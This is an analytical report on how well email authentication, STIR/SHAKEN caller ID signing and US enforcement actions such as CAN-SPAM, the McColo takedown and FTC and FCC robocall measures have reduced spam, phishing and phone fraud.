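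The 35% drop in scam reports is a better measure, but Wen credited it to the security features that Gmail had launched over the past year, including the new AI models, and didn't mention authentication. The bulk-sender rules took effect that same year, so they may well have contributed, but we can't tell from the figure by how much. Google may be able to estimate their effect. The rules cover personal Gmail accounts but not Workspace, its service for organisations, so it could compare how scam reports changed in the two groups. The comparison would be rough, because the two groups receive different scams.

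Complaints to the FBI are a partial outside check. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows that phishing and spoofing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024, also a 35% drop, and then barely changed in 2025. The timing fits the Gmail and Yahoo mandates. But the category also covers texts and phone calls, and few victims file complaints, so the drop is only weak evidence that authentication reduced phishing.

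### Scammers authenticate too

Scammers don't need to forge an address if they can get one that passes authentication. In PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, only 10% forged the sender's address, according to *PiMRef* (2025). The other 90% used an address the sender controlled and relied on the content to deceive. There is no matching figure from before DMARC, so it isn't clear how much of this is adaptation to authentication. Some of these scammers may never have used spoofing. A collection of reported emails also leaves out the spoofed messages that servers refused.

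Cloudflare, an internet security company, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it analysed had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a spammer can pass SPF or DKIM with any domain they own, even if it doesn't match the From address the recipient sees.

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 800,000 phishing emails that had reached Barracuda's customers in three separate months of 2020 and 2021. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing emails passed DMARC, while only 30% of the legitimate ones did.

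This made a failed check nearly useless as a warning. Legitimate emails outnumbered phishing by about 9,200 to 1 that month. About 90% of the phishing and 70% of the legitimate mail did not pass DMARC, so a message that did not pass was only about 1.3 times as likely to be phishing as the average message (89.6 ÷ 70), or roughly 1 in 7,200 instead of 1 in 9,200. When Luo and colleagues trained software to detect phishing, the authentication results were its least useful evidence.

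These data predate the mandates. If nearly all legitimate bulk mail now passes authentication, a failure should be a much stronger warning than it was in 2020, which may be the mandates' most valuable effect on filtering. But if spammers have also adopted the standards, passing should be weaker evidence that a sender is honest.

There was also still plenty of spoofing to stop. One machine rented from Amazon sent 1,324 phishing emails in January 2021, with 388 different "noreply" addresses in the From line. Luo and colleagues concluded that the sender was probably spoofing them. If so, strict DMARC policies on the domains in those addresses could have stopped most of the messages.

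### What a proven domain is good for

Supporters of email authentication mainly argue that it gives receivers something to attach a reputation to. They never expected it to identify bad senders by itself. When anyone could write bank.example in the From line, a provider that penalised the domain for sending spam might have been punishing the bank for a stranger's messages. Herr and Levine explain that messages that pass DMARC form a stream of mail reliably associated with the domain, so receivers can judge the domain by that stream. Messages that fail should not affect its reputation.

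Luo and colleagues found that more than a third of the phishing emails in their data came from highly reputable networks, and three networks owned by Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 31% of the total. A company can't block those networks, because they also sent about 60% of the legitimate mail. Thousands of unrelated customers share them, and an authenticated domain lets a receiver penalise one customer without affecting the rest.

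Google advises bulk senders to keep spam reports from Gmail users below 0.1% of their messages and never to reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports a day for a domain that sends 5,000 messages a day. Once a domain crosses the 5,000 mark, Google permanently classifies it as a bulk sender, so reducing its volume later doesn't exempt it from the rules.

Spammers can respond by abandoning the domain and registering another. Cloudflare found newly registered domains in 30% of the threats it detected. Receivers can treat a domain with no history as suspicious, and Google enforces its rules faster on new bulk senders. But honest new businesses also start without a history, so stricter treatment of new domains wrongly flags more of their email.

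The networks that scammers sent from were often short-lived as well. Luo and colleagues identified 132 networks with an unusually high share of phishing in at least one of the three months, but only nine had one in all three. Barracuda added a detector that continually updated each network's record, and it found 3% to 5% more attacks than the company's existing software, a useful but modest gain.

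Authentication can also help catch lookalike domains when a filter checks the email's content. PiMRef, a research system, compares the organisation an email claims to come from with the domain that sent it, and would find a mismatch in a message that poses as a bank but comes from bank-secure.example. It relies on DMARC to stop exact forgeries of bank.example, which it would miss because the name and domain agree. DMARC forces the scammer to use a different domain, which creates the mismatch that PiMRef looks for.

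### When the sender's reputation is real

Scammers who take over a real mailbox benefit from the reputation it has built over years of good behaviour. Their messages leave from the right server with a valid signature, so they pass every authentication check. DMARC checks only the domain, so it can't verify that the right person at a company sent a message.

Scammers can also exploit a trusted sender's reputation by replaying its signed mail. A DKIM signature covers a message's text but not the list of people the server delivers it to. This lets the signature survive forwarding, but it also means that someone who obtains one signed message can send copies to people the signer never wrote to, and those copies will still verify. The scammer can't change the signed text, so the original message must already be useful for the scam. Signers can limit the damage by setting an expiry time on signatures,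 and large providers can look for unusual numbers of copies of one signed message.

SPF has a related weakness. Herr and Levine write that many domain owners have published extremely broad lists of permitted machines, partly because receivers rarely enforced them. Someone else who can send from one of those machines may then pass as the owner. The group that revised DMARC considered dropping SPF from it but could not agree.

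Business email compromise exploits most of these gaps. The scammer needs to convince only one person who can approve a payment, and may use a lookalike domain, a display name or a hijacked mailbox. In March 2025, an older person buying a property in Missouri received wire instructions for more than $1.3 million that appeared to come from the title company. The FBI describes the message as a "compromised email", which suggests that the scammer had access to a real account. If so, authentication checks would not have flagged it.

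The bulk-sender rules were never likely to do much about business email compromise. A fraud that needs only a few messages stays far below the rules' threshold of 5,000 a day. The rules also cover consumer mailboxes, but business email compromise mostly targets people at work, whose employers choose their own email settings.

Reported losses have stayed close to $3 billion a year since the mandates began:

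| Business email compromise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | about $137,000 | about $129,000 | about $123,000 |

Losses fell 6% in 2024 and rose 10% in 2025, when complaints rose by almost 16%. Better reporting could explain some of that rise, and losses might have been higher still without authentication. But there is no sign in these numbers that the mandates reduced this kind of fraud. It made up about 2.5% of all complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025 but almost 15% of the money lost. Phishing and spoofing made up 19% of complaints and about 1% of losses, although some of the larger frauds the FBI counts in other categories probably began with a phishing message.

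## What did caller ID authentication change?

STIR/SHAKEN does for phone calls roughly what DKIM does for email. The company that puts a call on the network signs it, and the company that delivers it checks the signature. Under the TRACED Act, a 2019 law against robocalls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to have the system working by 30 June 2021. Most smaller ones had until 2022 or 2023.

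### One call from end to end

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how phone companies authenticate calls. When a dental clinic calls a patient, the clinic's phone company, known as the originating provider, creates a small record called a PASSporT. It contains the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time, and a grade for how much the company knows about the caller. The company signs the record with its private key and adds it to the message that sets up the call, with a link to the matching public key.

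The record travels with the call through any companies in between. The patient's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. If it is valid, the company knows who vouched for the call and that nobody has changed the caller's number since. A scammer can't reuse the record to call other people, the way they could resend a DKIM-signed email, because it includes the number being called.

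The grade, or attestation, depends on what the signing company knows:

| Grade | Company put the call on the network | Company can identify its customer | Company has verified the customer's right to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The clinic's calls get an A if it rents its number from the same company that carries them. With an A, the phone company is claiming that the number isn't spoofed. A doctor who calls from a personal mobile but shows the office number would normally get a B, because the mobile company knows the doctor but may be unable to confirm who holds the office number. A company gives a C when it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad. B and C calls may therefore be legitimate.

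Anyone who buys an email domain can publish a key for it, but a phone company needs permission to sign calls. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the rules, and a company, iconectiv, applies them and gives approved phone companies a token. They take the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate they sign with. Companies have to show the token again to replace expired certificates, and the Governance Authority can revoke the token.

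This vetting covers phone companies, which are responsible for vetting their own callers. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number, with only a warning that the company's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is.

### Calls that lose their signature

Only internet-based (SIP) networks can carry the signature. If any link between the two companies uses older technology such as SS7, the signature disappears, and converting the call back to SIP later doesn't restore it. If each link on a route has a 90% chance of being internet-based, a call that crosses four links has a 66% chance of arriving with its signature (0.9⁴).

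Calls between the largest carriers cross few such links. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for phone companies, reported that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The share for the largest carriers was already 85% in 2023, according to TNS (2024), so they appear to have made little progress since. TNS attributes part of the gap to smaller carriers having a different financial case for modernising their networks.

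TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes a broader measure. It collects data from hundreds of phone companies on the calls they receive from other companies:

| Month | Share of calls that arrived signed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% |
| September 2025 | 38% |
| December 2025 | 44.4% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

In May 2026 the FCC cited the drop to 38% as a sign that the problem might be getting worse. By then the share had begun to recover, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) records the highest level in more than five years of monthly data. TransNexus does not explain the recovery, and almost half of the calls still arrived without a signature to check.

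Some of the missing signatures may have been removed deliberately. TransNexus told the FCC that some companies sign their calls, as the rules require, and then send them over an older link to "launder" their identity. Banking and debt collection groups made a similar accusation about scam calls. But companies also choose routes by price, and the cheapest one may happen to include an older link. The data do not distinguish companies that chose a route for its price from those that chose it to hide their identity.

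The rules partly make up for lost signatures. If the first company in the middle of the route receives an unsigned call directly from the originating provider and will pass it on over the internet, it must sign the call. It can only give the call a C, and any older link further along will strip that signature too.

Calls from abroad also get a C at best under the rules. The US company that receives them, called a gateway provider, must sign any unsigned call that displays a US number, but it has no relationship with the caller. The recipient's phone company can at least use a C to identify where the call entered the country.

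Many illegal callers avoid the gateway. A consultant for the American Bankers Association found that they typically set up a phone company in the US to place the calls. When someone answers, a second internet call connects that person to a scammer at an overseas call centre. The first call is domestic, so a US company grades it, and the scammers may own that company.

### An A for a paying customer

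Originating providers grade their own customers and earn money from those customers' calls. Numeracle, a company that helps businesses get their calls recognised as legitimate, told the FCC that these providers earn money for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". ZipDX, a conference-call company that investigates robocalls, complained that some companies with signing tokens accept any customer who pays.

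In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers it used, and did not check who held the displayed number.

Honest phone companies can also find it hard to justify an A. Many businesses rent numbers from one phone company and place calls through another, which has no record of who holds the numbers. Others buy service from a reseller, which may have bought it from another reseller. The company that signs the call may then know only the reseller it sells to.

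An A-level attestation seems easy to get. At one of the two honeypots that Prasad and colleagues studied, 30.4% of unsolicited calls carried an A and 38.5% had no signature. At the other, 44.3% carried an A. In the TransNexus data for August 2026, 33.8% of all calls had an A. The periods and samples differ, but if an A were strong evidence of a wanted call, it should have been much rarer at the honeypots than among all calls.

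The credit bureau TransUnion, using TransNexus data, told the FCC that 89.4% of the calls from the ten most prolific robocall signers carried an A. TransNexus picks these ten each month by the share of their signed calls that it identifies as robocalls. The figure has since varied widely. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* shows the ten shifting towards B in October and November 2025, then returning to 88.1% A in December. The figure was 98.6% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) and 71% a month later, with most of the rest graded C. Because the group has only ten companies, one company joining it or changing its policy could account for much of this variation.

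Some of the callers behind the honeypot figures and the 89.4% had probably rented their numbers properly, and under the rules their calls should get an A even if they are unwelcome. Those figures therefore don't prove that the grades were wrong. Calls from invalid numbers are a better test, because nobody can have a right to use such a number and any A is a mistake. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%.

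The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. This is slightly weaker evidence, because a B can be correct for a spoofed call if the phone company could identify its customer. But a correct B would protect a bank's customers no better, since the call still reached them with the bank's number on the screen.

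Companies may also grade calls too low on purpose. ZipDX gave the FCC evidence that some do this to attract less scrutiny. The August 2026 data fit this but don't prove it. Calls graded C jumped to 27% of the signed traffic from the top ten robocall signers, and 69% of those C calls were robocalls.

A wrongly low grade can hurt legitimate callers. Convo provides a video relay service, in which an interpreter speaks on the phone for a deaf caller who signs. Convo's phone company said that calls from Convo's users would get a grade of C. Convo feared that other companies would block those calls or label them as spam.

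### How much an A is worth

Despite the abuse, the grades still give some indication of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, 3.8% of those with a B, and 7.8% of those with a C, compared with 3.2% of all calls. Calls with an A were thus half as likely as the average call to be identified as robocalls, and calls with a C were about 2.4 times as likely. A C was a better warning than a failed DMARC check was in 2020, when a failure raised the odds of phishing only 1.3 times.

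A C rating still isn't enough reason to block a call. More than 92% of the calls with a C were not robocalls, so a company that blocked them all would stop about twelve other calls for every robocall.

Most calls with an A are harmless, but they are so numerous that they include a large share of robocalls. Of every 10,000 calls in the August data, 3,380 had an A, and about 54 of those were robocalls. The 570 with a B included about 22 robocalls, and the 800 with a C about 62. Of the robocalls that had a grade, 39% had an A, and a filter that let through every call with an A would miss them.

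Phone companies feed the grades into the software that blocks and labels calls, although Numeracle complained that the software often ignores them. Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark because it indicates where a call came from but doesn't prove who made it.

### Did robocalls decline?

Prasad and colleagues found that robocall volumes fell slowly, by 25% to 50% over roughly five years to 2024. Some of the same researchers had reported a steady rate of unwanted calls in 2020, but that study covered only 11 months, too short a period to detect a slow trend.

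The researchers could not attribute the decline to any single factor. The signing deadline fell in the middle of the period, as did new blocking rules, more tracebacks and enforcement against individual phone companies. The robocallers who remained had adapted to STIR/SHAKEN, so the study offers little evidence that signatures drove robocallers out. A honeypot would also record a decline if robocallers got better at choosing numbers that belong to real people.

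YouMail's estimates, which come from real users, show no clear decline in 2025. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) puts the October total nearly 24% below that of October 2024. But the total for the first ten months was 44.5 billion, just under 2% more than in the same period of 2024. October was a low point, and the monthly total was back above 4 billion by December.

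Telemarketing and scam calls rose faster, by 15.6% in 2025, to about 2.56 billion a month. If total robocalls grew by only 2%, reminders and notifications must have fallen by roughly an eighth. That is possible, but YouMail may also have changed how it sorted calls, as it did in May 2026.

Some published tables appear to mix these two series, giving all robocalls up to 2021 and only telemarketing and scam calls from 2022. In the first ten months of 2025, YouMail counted an average of 4.45 billion robocalls a month, so switching to the 2.56 billion figure would show a 42% drop even if the number of calls had not changed. In such a table, the false drop would come just after the June 2021 deadline and make STIR/SHAKEN look very effective. A sudden fall from more than 4 billion calls a month to between 2 and 3 billion probably reflects a change in which calls are counted.

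Americans' reported losses to phone fraud also rose about 16%, from $948 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2025. More victims may have come forward, but the figures are not evidence that signed calls made phone fraud less profitable.

### A failure, or something to build on

Five years of results from STIR/SHAKEN have disappointed people who hoped it would stop robocalls. Numeracle told the FCC that trusting phone companies to grade their own calls "has failed". Prasad and colleagues conclude that the system has not dramatically reduced robocall volumes. Olivia Trusty, one of the three FCC commissioners, was milder, blaming inconsistent use of the system for "uneven results" that give scammers room to continue (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026).

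However, few in the industry want to abandon it. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises what 13 groups and individuals told the FCC as it prepared a report to Congress. Eight complained about older links and five about undeserved A ratings, but they mostly proposed wider use and stricter enforcement. Numeracle itself called the system fundamentally sound. Many of these companies have already paid for it or sell services based on it, so their support is not surprising.

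The argument for keeping caller ID authentication resembles the one for DMARC. A valid signature identifies the company that vouched for a call, whatever grade the company gave the call. Investigators can go straight to that company instead of asking each one along the route. ZipDX reported that in about 65% of tracebacks, the originating provider had signed the call.

Phone companies could also judge a call by the record of its signer, which is much harder to replace than a phone number. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90%. A list of 45 carriers is far shorter than a blocklist of individual numbers. The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies must describe how they prevent illegal calls, has about 10,900 listed, so 45 is about 0.4% of the total.

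ZipDX suggests that a mobile company could let its customers send calls from suspect signers straight to voicemail. An honest caller using a bad phone company could still leave a message. The scheme would work less well if the worst companies closed and reopened under new names, just as spammers register new domains. But a new phone company needs a token and a database filing before it can operate normally, whereas a spammer can register a domain in minutes.

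Phone companies often had this information and did not act on it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, described numerous tracebacks of scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco. The companies that received those calls learned their source from the tracebacks and kept accepting them. A signature makes it easier to identify a bad company, but blocking its calls still requires another company to be willing to lose its business.

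### What the FCC proposed in 2026

On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed rules aimed at that problem. Phone companies already have to take reasonable steps against upstream providers that send them a high volume of illegal traffic, but they can choose the steps. The proposal would require them to prevent all illegal calls from those providers and would set minimum checks. They would have to collect a provider's real business address, the names of anyone owning 10% or more, and information about any investigations of the company or its leaders in the past five years. They would also have to verify the information, monitor the traffic and respond to what they found.

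The FCC wants to write the conditions for grades A, B and C into its own rules and restrict how companies can satisfy them. A company could show that a customer has a right to a number if it had assigned the number itself. It could also use a delegate certificate, which the company that issued the number gives to the customer and any other phone company can check. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not count. The rules would also ban deliberately wrong grades and the sale of higher ones. The FCC asked for evidence of how common such sales are.

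Resellers would have to grade calls from the customers they serve directly, which addresses the problem that the signing company may not know the caller. But the signing company might then have to sign a call with an A grade it can't check. The FCC asked for comments on this problem and on whether resellers should sign with their own certificates.

Several proposals deal with missing signatures. Companies could not choose an older link when an internet route was available. They would have to block unsigned internet calls from other US companies, except emergency calls. Every company in the middle of a route would have to sign calls that reach it over older links. The FCC itself asked whether blocking unsigned internet calls might lead bad companies to connect only through older links, where the rule would not apply.

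The proposed base fines are $1,000 per call for a wrong grade or a missing signature, and $2,500 per call for failing to check an upstream provider. At the first rate, Lingo's fine for its 3,978 calls would have been almost $4 million. The rules could take effect no sooner than 12 months after the final version is published, so even if they were decided at the end of 2026, the current system would stay in place until the end of 2027.

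In July 2026, the FCC (2026) also proposed stricter requirements for filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. In September, it sought comment on a robocall scorecard, which could help customers and other phone companies compare providers' records (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard*, 2026).

In November the FCC adopted binding rules on who can obtain phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new national security certifications to get US numbers directly, and that this also applies to companies that already have access. Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that the FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access. A robocaller can still rent numbers from a company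 that has direct access, so the effect will depend on how carefully those companies check their customers.

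## Did takedowns, fines and blocking orders reduce fraud?

Filters and signatures leave scammers free to try again. Authorities have also tried to shut down scam operations by pursuing the senders or acting against the companies that carry their messages. Researchers have measured some of the results, for email since the 2000s and for phone calls more recently.

### A law aimed at spammers

The CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email, took effect in January 2004. It allows unsolicited email, but senders must use accurate headers and subject lines, give a physical address and let people opt out. The worst violators can go to prison. Recipients can't sue under the law, so the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers do most of the enforcement.

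In December 2005 the FTC told Congress that the CAN-SPAM Act was effective and that people were receiving less spam than in 2003. It had brought 21 cases by then, but it also credited better filters, and it thought technology might be the most useful tool against "outlaw" spammers, who ignored the law and hid their identities. Filtering companies disagreed about whether spam had declined. According to the legal news site Out-Law, MX Logic found that spam's share of all email had fallen to 67%. MessageLabs had reported a rise from 60% to 80% during the law's first year.

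In *CAN SPAM Act*, the criminologist Kigerl (2009) ran a more careful test on 2.07 million spam emails sent to honeypot addresses between 1998 and 2008. The law had no observable effect on the monthly number of messages after January 2004. It also had no observable effect on the number sent from the US, so spammers had not visibly moved abroad to escape it. Compliance with two of the law's requirements did not change, and compliance with a third got worse. An earlier and much smaller study that Kigerl cites found that 14.3% of spam met the law's basic requirements six months after it took effect, and 5.7% two years later.

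A before-and-after comparison ignores how much a law is enforced, and a law that nobody enforces is unlikely to deter anyone. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, therefore compared spam with enforcement, month by month, in 5.5 million messages received up to November 2013. Months with more ongoing trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam. Fines made no difference, perhaps because many spammers earned enough to pay them. More news of spammers being detained was associated with more spam, but more total days in detention were associated with less. Kigerl suggests that short detentions emboldened other spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

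That explanation is a guess, and the study can't rule out others. It measured enforcement by news reports, and editors may cover spam arrests more when spam is already growing. It also compared several kinds of punishment against one series of spam counts, so a few of the relationships could be due to chance. The finding that fines had no effect is easier to believe because it fits what later happened with robocalls.

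### Disconnecting McColo

In November 2008, spam fell further in a day than it had in almost five years under CAN-SPAM, after two companies cut McColo off from the internet without a court order. McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers. Some of its customers used them to control botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Complaints to McColo had achieved little. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes how the Washington Post then showed its findings to the two companies that provided McColo's internet connection, and both dropped it as a customer on 11 November.

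The computers in six major botnets were still infected, but they had lost contact with the servers that directed their spam. Google's *2008* (2009) reported a 70% drop in spam in the mail it filtered for businesses. On 15 November, McColo found a reseller willing to reconnect it. According to Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, the botnets sent spam again for the few hours the connection lasted. The drop was therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

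Spam fell less for some recipients than others, and the smallest reported decline was 5%. Clayton studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found that McColo's botnets had sent much of the spam that was easiest to block. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 messages addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Blocklists also caught far fewer messages, a steeper fall than in spam as a whole. A provider that relied on such checks would have seen a smaller percentage drop in the spam that reached its customers than the headline figures implied.

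Spam began to rise again after two weeks. Google reported in late January that it was up 156% since November. If Google measured from the low point, spam was back to about 77% of its old level (0.30 × 2.56). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) puts the full recovery in the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. Still, if volume climbed steadily from 30% to 100% over those months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the old rate, a large effect for two companies dropping one customer.

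Later takedowns achieved less:

| Takedown | What happened to spam |
|---|---|
| McColo, a hosting company, November 2008 | Fell about 70%, recovered in about four months |
| 3FN, an internet provider, 2009 | Recovered in less than a month |
| Real Host, an internet provider, 2009 | Recovered in two days |
| Mega-D, Waledac and other botnets, late 2009 to early 2010 | Held relatively steady in early 2010 |

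These figures all come from Google's business filtering service, so they at least use the same measure. According to Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), McColo's shutdown worked so well because McColo hosted the controls for botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam. Spammers seem to have learned not to depend on one host. Google suspected that they were building sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or running their botnets below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new provider. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) concluded that there was no shortage of botnets, and that a spammer who lost one would buy, rent or build another.

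### A list for honest callers, and fines that go unpaid

US regulators also started with the callers when tackling unwanted phone calls. The National Do Not Call Registry opened in June 2003, and people added more than 10 million numbers in four days. Telemarketers must check the list at least every 31 days and stop calling the numbers on it. Most people who registered early soon noticed fewer sales calls. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) counted 258.5 million active registrations in September 2025.

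The registry affects only callers who check it. The number of organisations that did so fell from 12,107 in fiscal 2021 to 9,725 in fiscal 2025. A scammer calling from abroad under a false number has no reason to check it, and may even benefit from the rule because people get fewer legitimate sales calls.

Complaints about illegal robocalls rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017, as internet calling made the calls cheap. Complaints then fell to about 92,000 a month in fiscal 2024 and rose to about 133,000 in 2025, still almost 65% below the 2017 level. Complaints about all unwanted calls, including live ones, fell from 5.0 million in 2021 to 2.6 million in fiscal 2025 (see FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025)).

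The FTC attributes the long decline in complaints partly to its enforcement. Better blocking is another likely cause, since people don't complain about calls they never receive. All the major phone companies now offer blocking or filtering, and Nomorobo, an app that grew out of an FTC competition, reports having stopped nearly 4.1 billion calls. Some people may also have given up complaining. The yearly totals show a clearer fall than Prasad and colleagues found in daily complaints between 2020 and 2024, possibly because a straight line fitted to a rise and then a fall can be almost flat.

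The FTC's lawsuits against callers and the firms that helped them take time. The agency has filed 173 since 2003, about eight a year, and has collected nearly $400 million. That is about $18 million a year, while Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025.

The FCC can impose very large fines, but robocallers rarely pay them. The agency cannot sue to collect, so it has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which often can't find the people responsible or gives other cases priority. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither agency collected any money in 2023 from the penalties the FCC imposed that year. The Justice Department actively pursued two of the nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

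Two cases from 2024 show that a large penalty may go uncollected or amount to little per call. A federal court entered a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man for thousands of spoofed robocalls. The Congressional Research Service describes this money as recovered, but the headline of the Justice Department announcement it cites reports only that the court entered the penalty. In the other case, a company accepted a $10 million penalty for helping to place billions of illegal robocalls, but the government suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it. Even if paid in full, the penalty would have been less than a cent per call.

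A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have let the FCC sue for unpaid fines if the Justice Department didn't act within a set period. This would help with cases the Justice Department considers low priority, but not with callers who can't be found or have no money left.

### Tracing a call

Phone companies are easier to find than callers because they need agreements with other companies to pass on their calls and, in the US, have to register with the FCC. But to act against the right company, investigators must know where a call entered the network.

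The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up in 2015, coordinates this work. It doesn't monitor all calls. It picks suspicious campaigns from complaints, reports by phone companies and police, and unusual calling patterns. Suppose it has a recording of a call that posed as Amazon:

1. Starting with the recipient's phone company, the group asks each company in turn which one handed it the call.
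2. The trace ends at the company that put the call on the network, or at a company that can't or won't answer.
3. The originating company must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, for example by closing the account.

Phone companies have 24 hours to answer each request to trace a call, and one that fails to cooperate risks losing its right to pass calls to other companies. But Prasad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a trace could take several days and that the group managed a few hundred a month. Americans receive about 4 billion robocalls a month, so that is roughly one trace for every 13 million calls. One trace can expose a company that carries millions of scam calls, so choosing the right calls to trace matters more than tracing a large share of them.

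Enforcement is easier when illegal traffic is concentrated, as it was with McColo. Just 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls that ZipDX analysed, so an investigator who starts with the worst carriers could reach most illegal calls with a few dozen cases, at least until the callers move to other carriers.

### Project Point of No Entry

The best evidence on enforcement against phone companies comes from the FTC's Project Point of No Entry, which targets the companies that let illegal foreign calls into the US. Prasad and colleagues studied 31 of its enforcement actions, which together listed 1,353 traced calls from December 2020 to October 2023, most with recordings. They grouped recordings with nearly identical audio into campaigns and looked for the same messages in the Robocall Observatory's recordings.

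The actions covered 5.5% of the Observatory's calls that the researchers could assign to a campaign. The researchers report that about 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped. Of the 1,925 campaigns in the Observatory's records that matched the FTC's recordings, only eight were still calling in 2024.

But most robocall campaigns stop even if the FTC doesn't target them. The Observatory identified 43,822 campaigns over five years, of which 1,621 were active in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, more than 96% of the campaigns that the FTC never targeted were also inactive that year. Targeted campaigns were still less likely to be active in 2024 (about 0.4%, compared with up to 3.9% of the others), but some of the others started only that year, too late for the FTC to have targeted them. The study did not compare targeted campaigns with similar untargeted ones, so we can't tell from the 99%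 how many would have continued without the FTC.

The researchers matched transcripts that were at least 90% alike. This is a sensible way to recognise the same recording, but it also counts a campaign as stopped if the scammer switches to a new script. The commercial honeypot RRAPTOR found 94 campaigns in 2024 that matched targeted ones. It has no records from before 2024, so nobody can calculate from its data what share of the targeted campaigns stopped.

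The campaigns that survived spread their calls over many carriers. Targeted campaigns used 1.62 carriers on average, but one that threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes used ten, and another that posed as Amazon used five. The FTC sends its orders to particular carriers, so a caller with accounts at ten can lose one and keep calling. Most of the surviving campaigns impersonated Amazon.

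Enforcement was also slow. Of the 101 targeted campaigns that the Observatory saw, it had recorded 96 before the first traced call in the FTC's files, by an average of 387 days. The enforcement action came later still. A campaign that has been running for more than a year before anyone acts has probably made most of its money, and stopping it mainly protects the people it would have called next.

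Reaching 5.5% of robocalls with 31 actions is efficient. At that rate, reaching half of all robocalls would take about 280 actions. It would probably take more, because the FTC started with some of the worst offenders and many of the remaining calls are legal.

The law on suing phone companies is also unsettled. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed a case that arose from the project. The judge ruled that the provider was protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields online services from liability for what other people communicate through them. If other courts agreed, the FTC would have to rely more on warning letters and on the FCC, which has its own powers over phone companies.

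### Orders that bind every company

A scammer can get around a blocking order to one phone company by switching to another, unless the order covers all of them. In July 2022 the FCC ordered every US phone company to stop carrying calls from one operation that sold car warranties. Warranty calls were among the 15 most common types in the traces that Prasad and colleagues studied.

By fiscal 2025, warranties ranked only sixth among the topics people chose when complaining to the FTC, and debt reduction ranked first. This fits a lasting fall in warranty calls, but it is weak evidence that the order worked. The category includes every warranty seller, three years had passed, and callers could have switched from warranties to debt relief.

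The FCC can also shut out a whole phone company by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, because other companies must refuse calls from any company that isn't listed there. In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why it shouldn't remove them. It removed 185 in early August 2025, all of which had turned up in at least one traceback. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others.

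The FCC removed most of these companies because of bad paperwork, so the number removed is a poor measure of how many scam calls it stopped. YouMail's robocall estimate dipped in October 2025, two months after the removals, but the dip was over by December. The removals may have briefly reduced robocalls, but the monthly totals often change by that much for other reasons.

Some removals are probably meant to be temporary, since a company that corrects its filing can argue for being listed again. Others may fail because companies certify their own efforts to stop robocalls, so the owner of a removed company may be able to register a new one and file again. The FCC's 2026 proposal to make phone companies vet their upstream providers is partly a response to this problem.

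Two bills in Congress would make starting over more expensive. The Senate version would require every phone company to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls in the US, and the House version would let the FCC require a bond of up to that amount. Unlike a fine, a bond is money the authorities can collect even if the company disappears. Insurers who stood to lose it would also have a reason to vet the companies they cover. But $100,000 is trivial for a large carrier and could be a burden for a small honest one.

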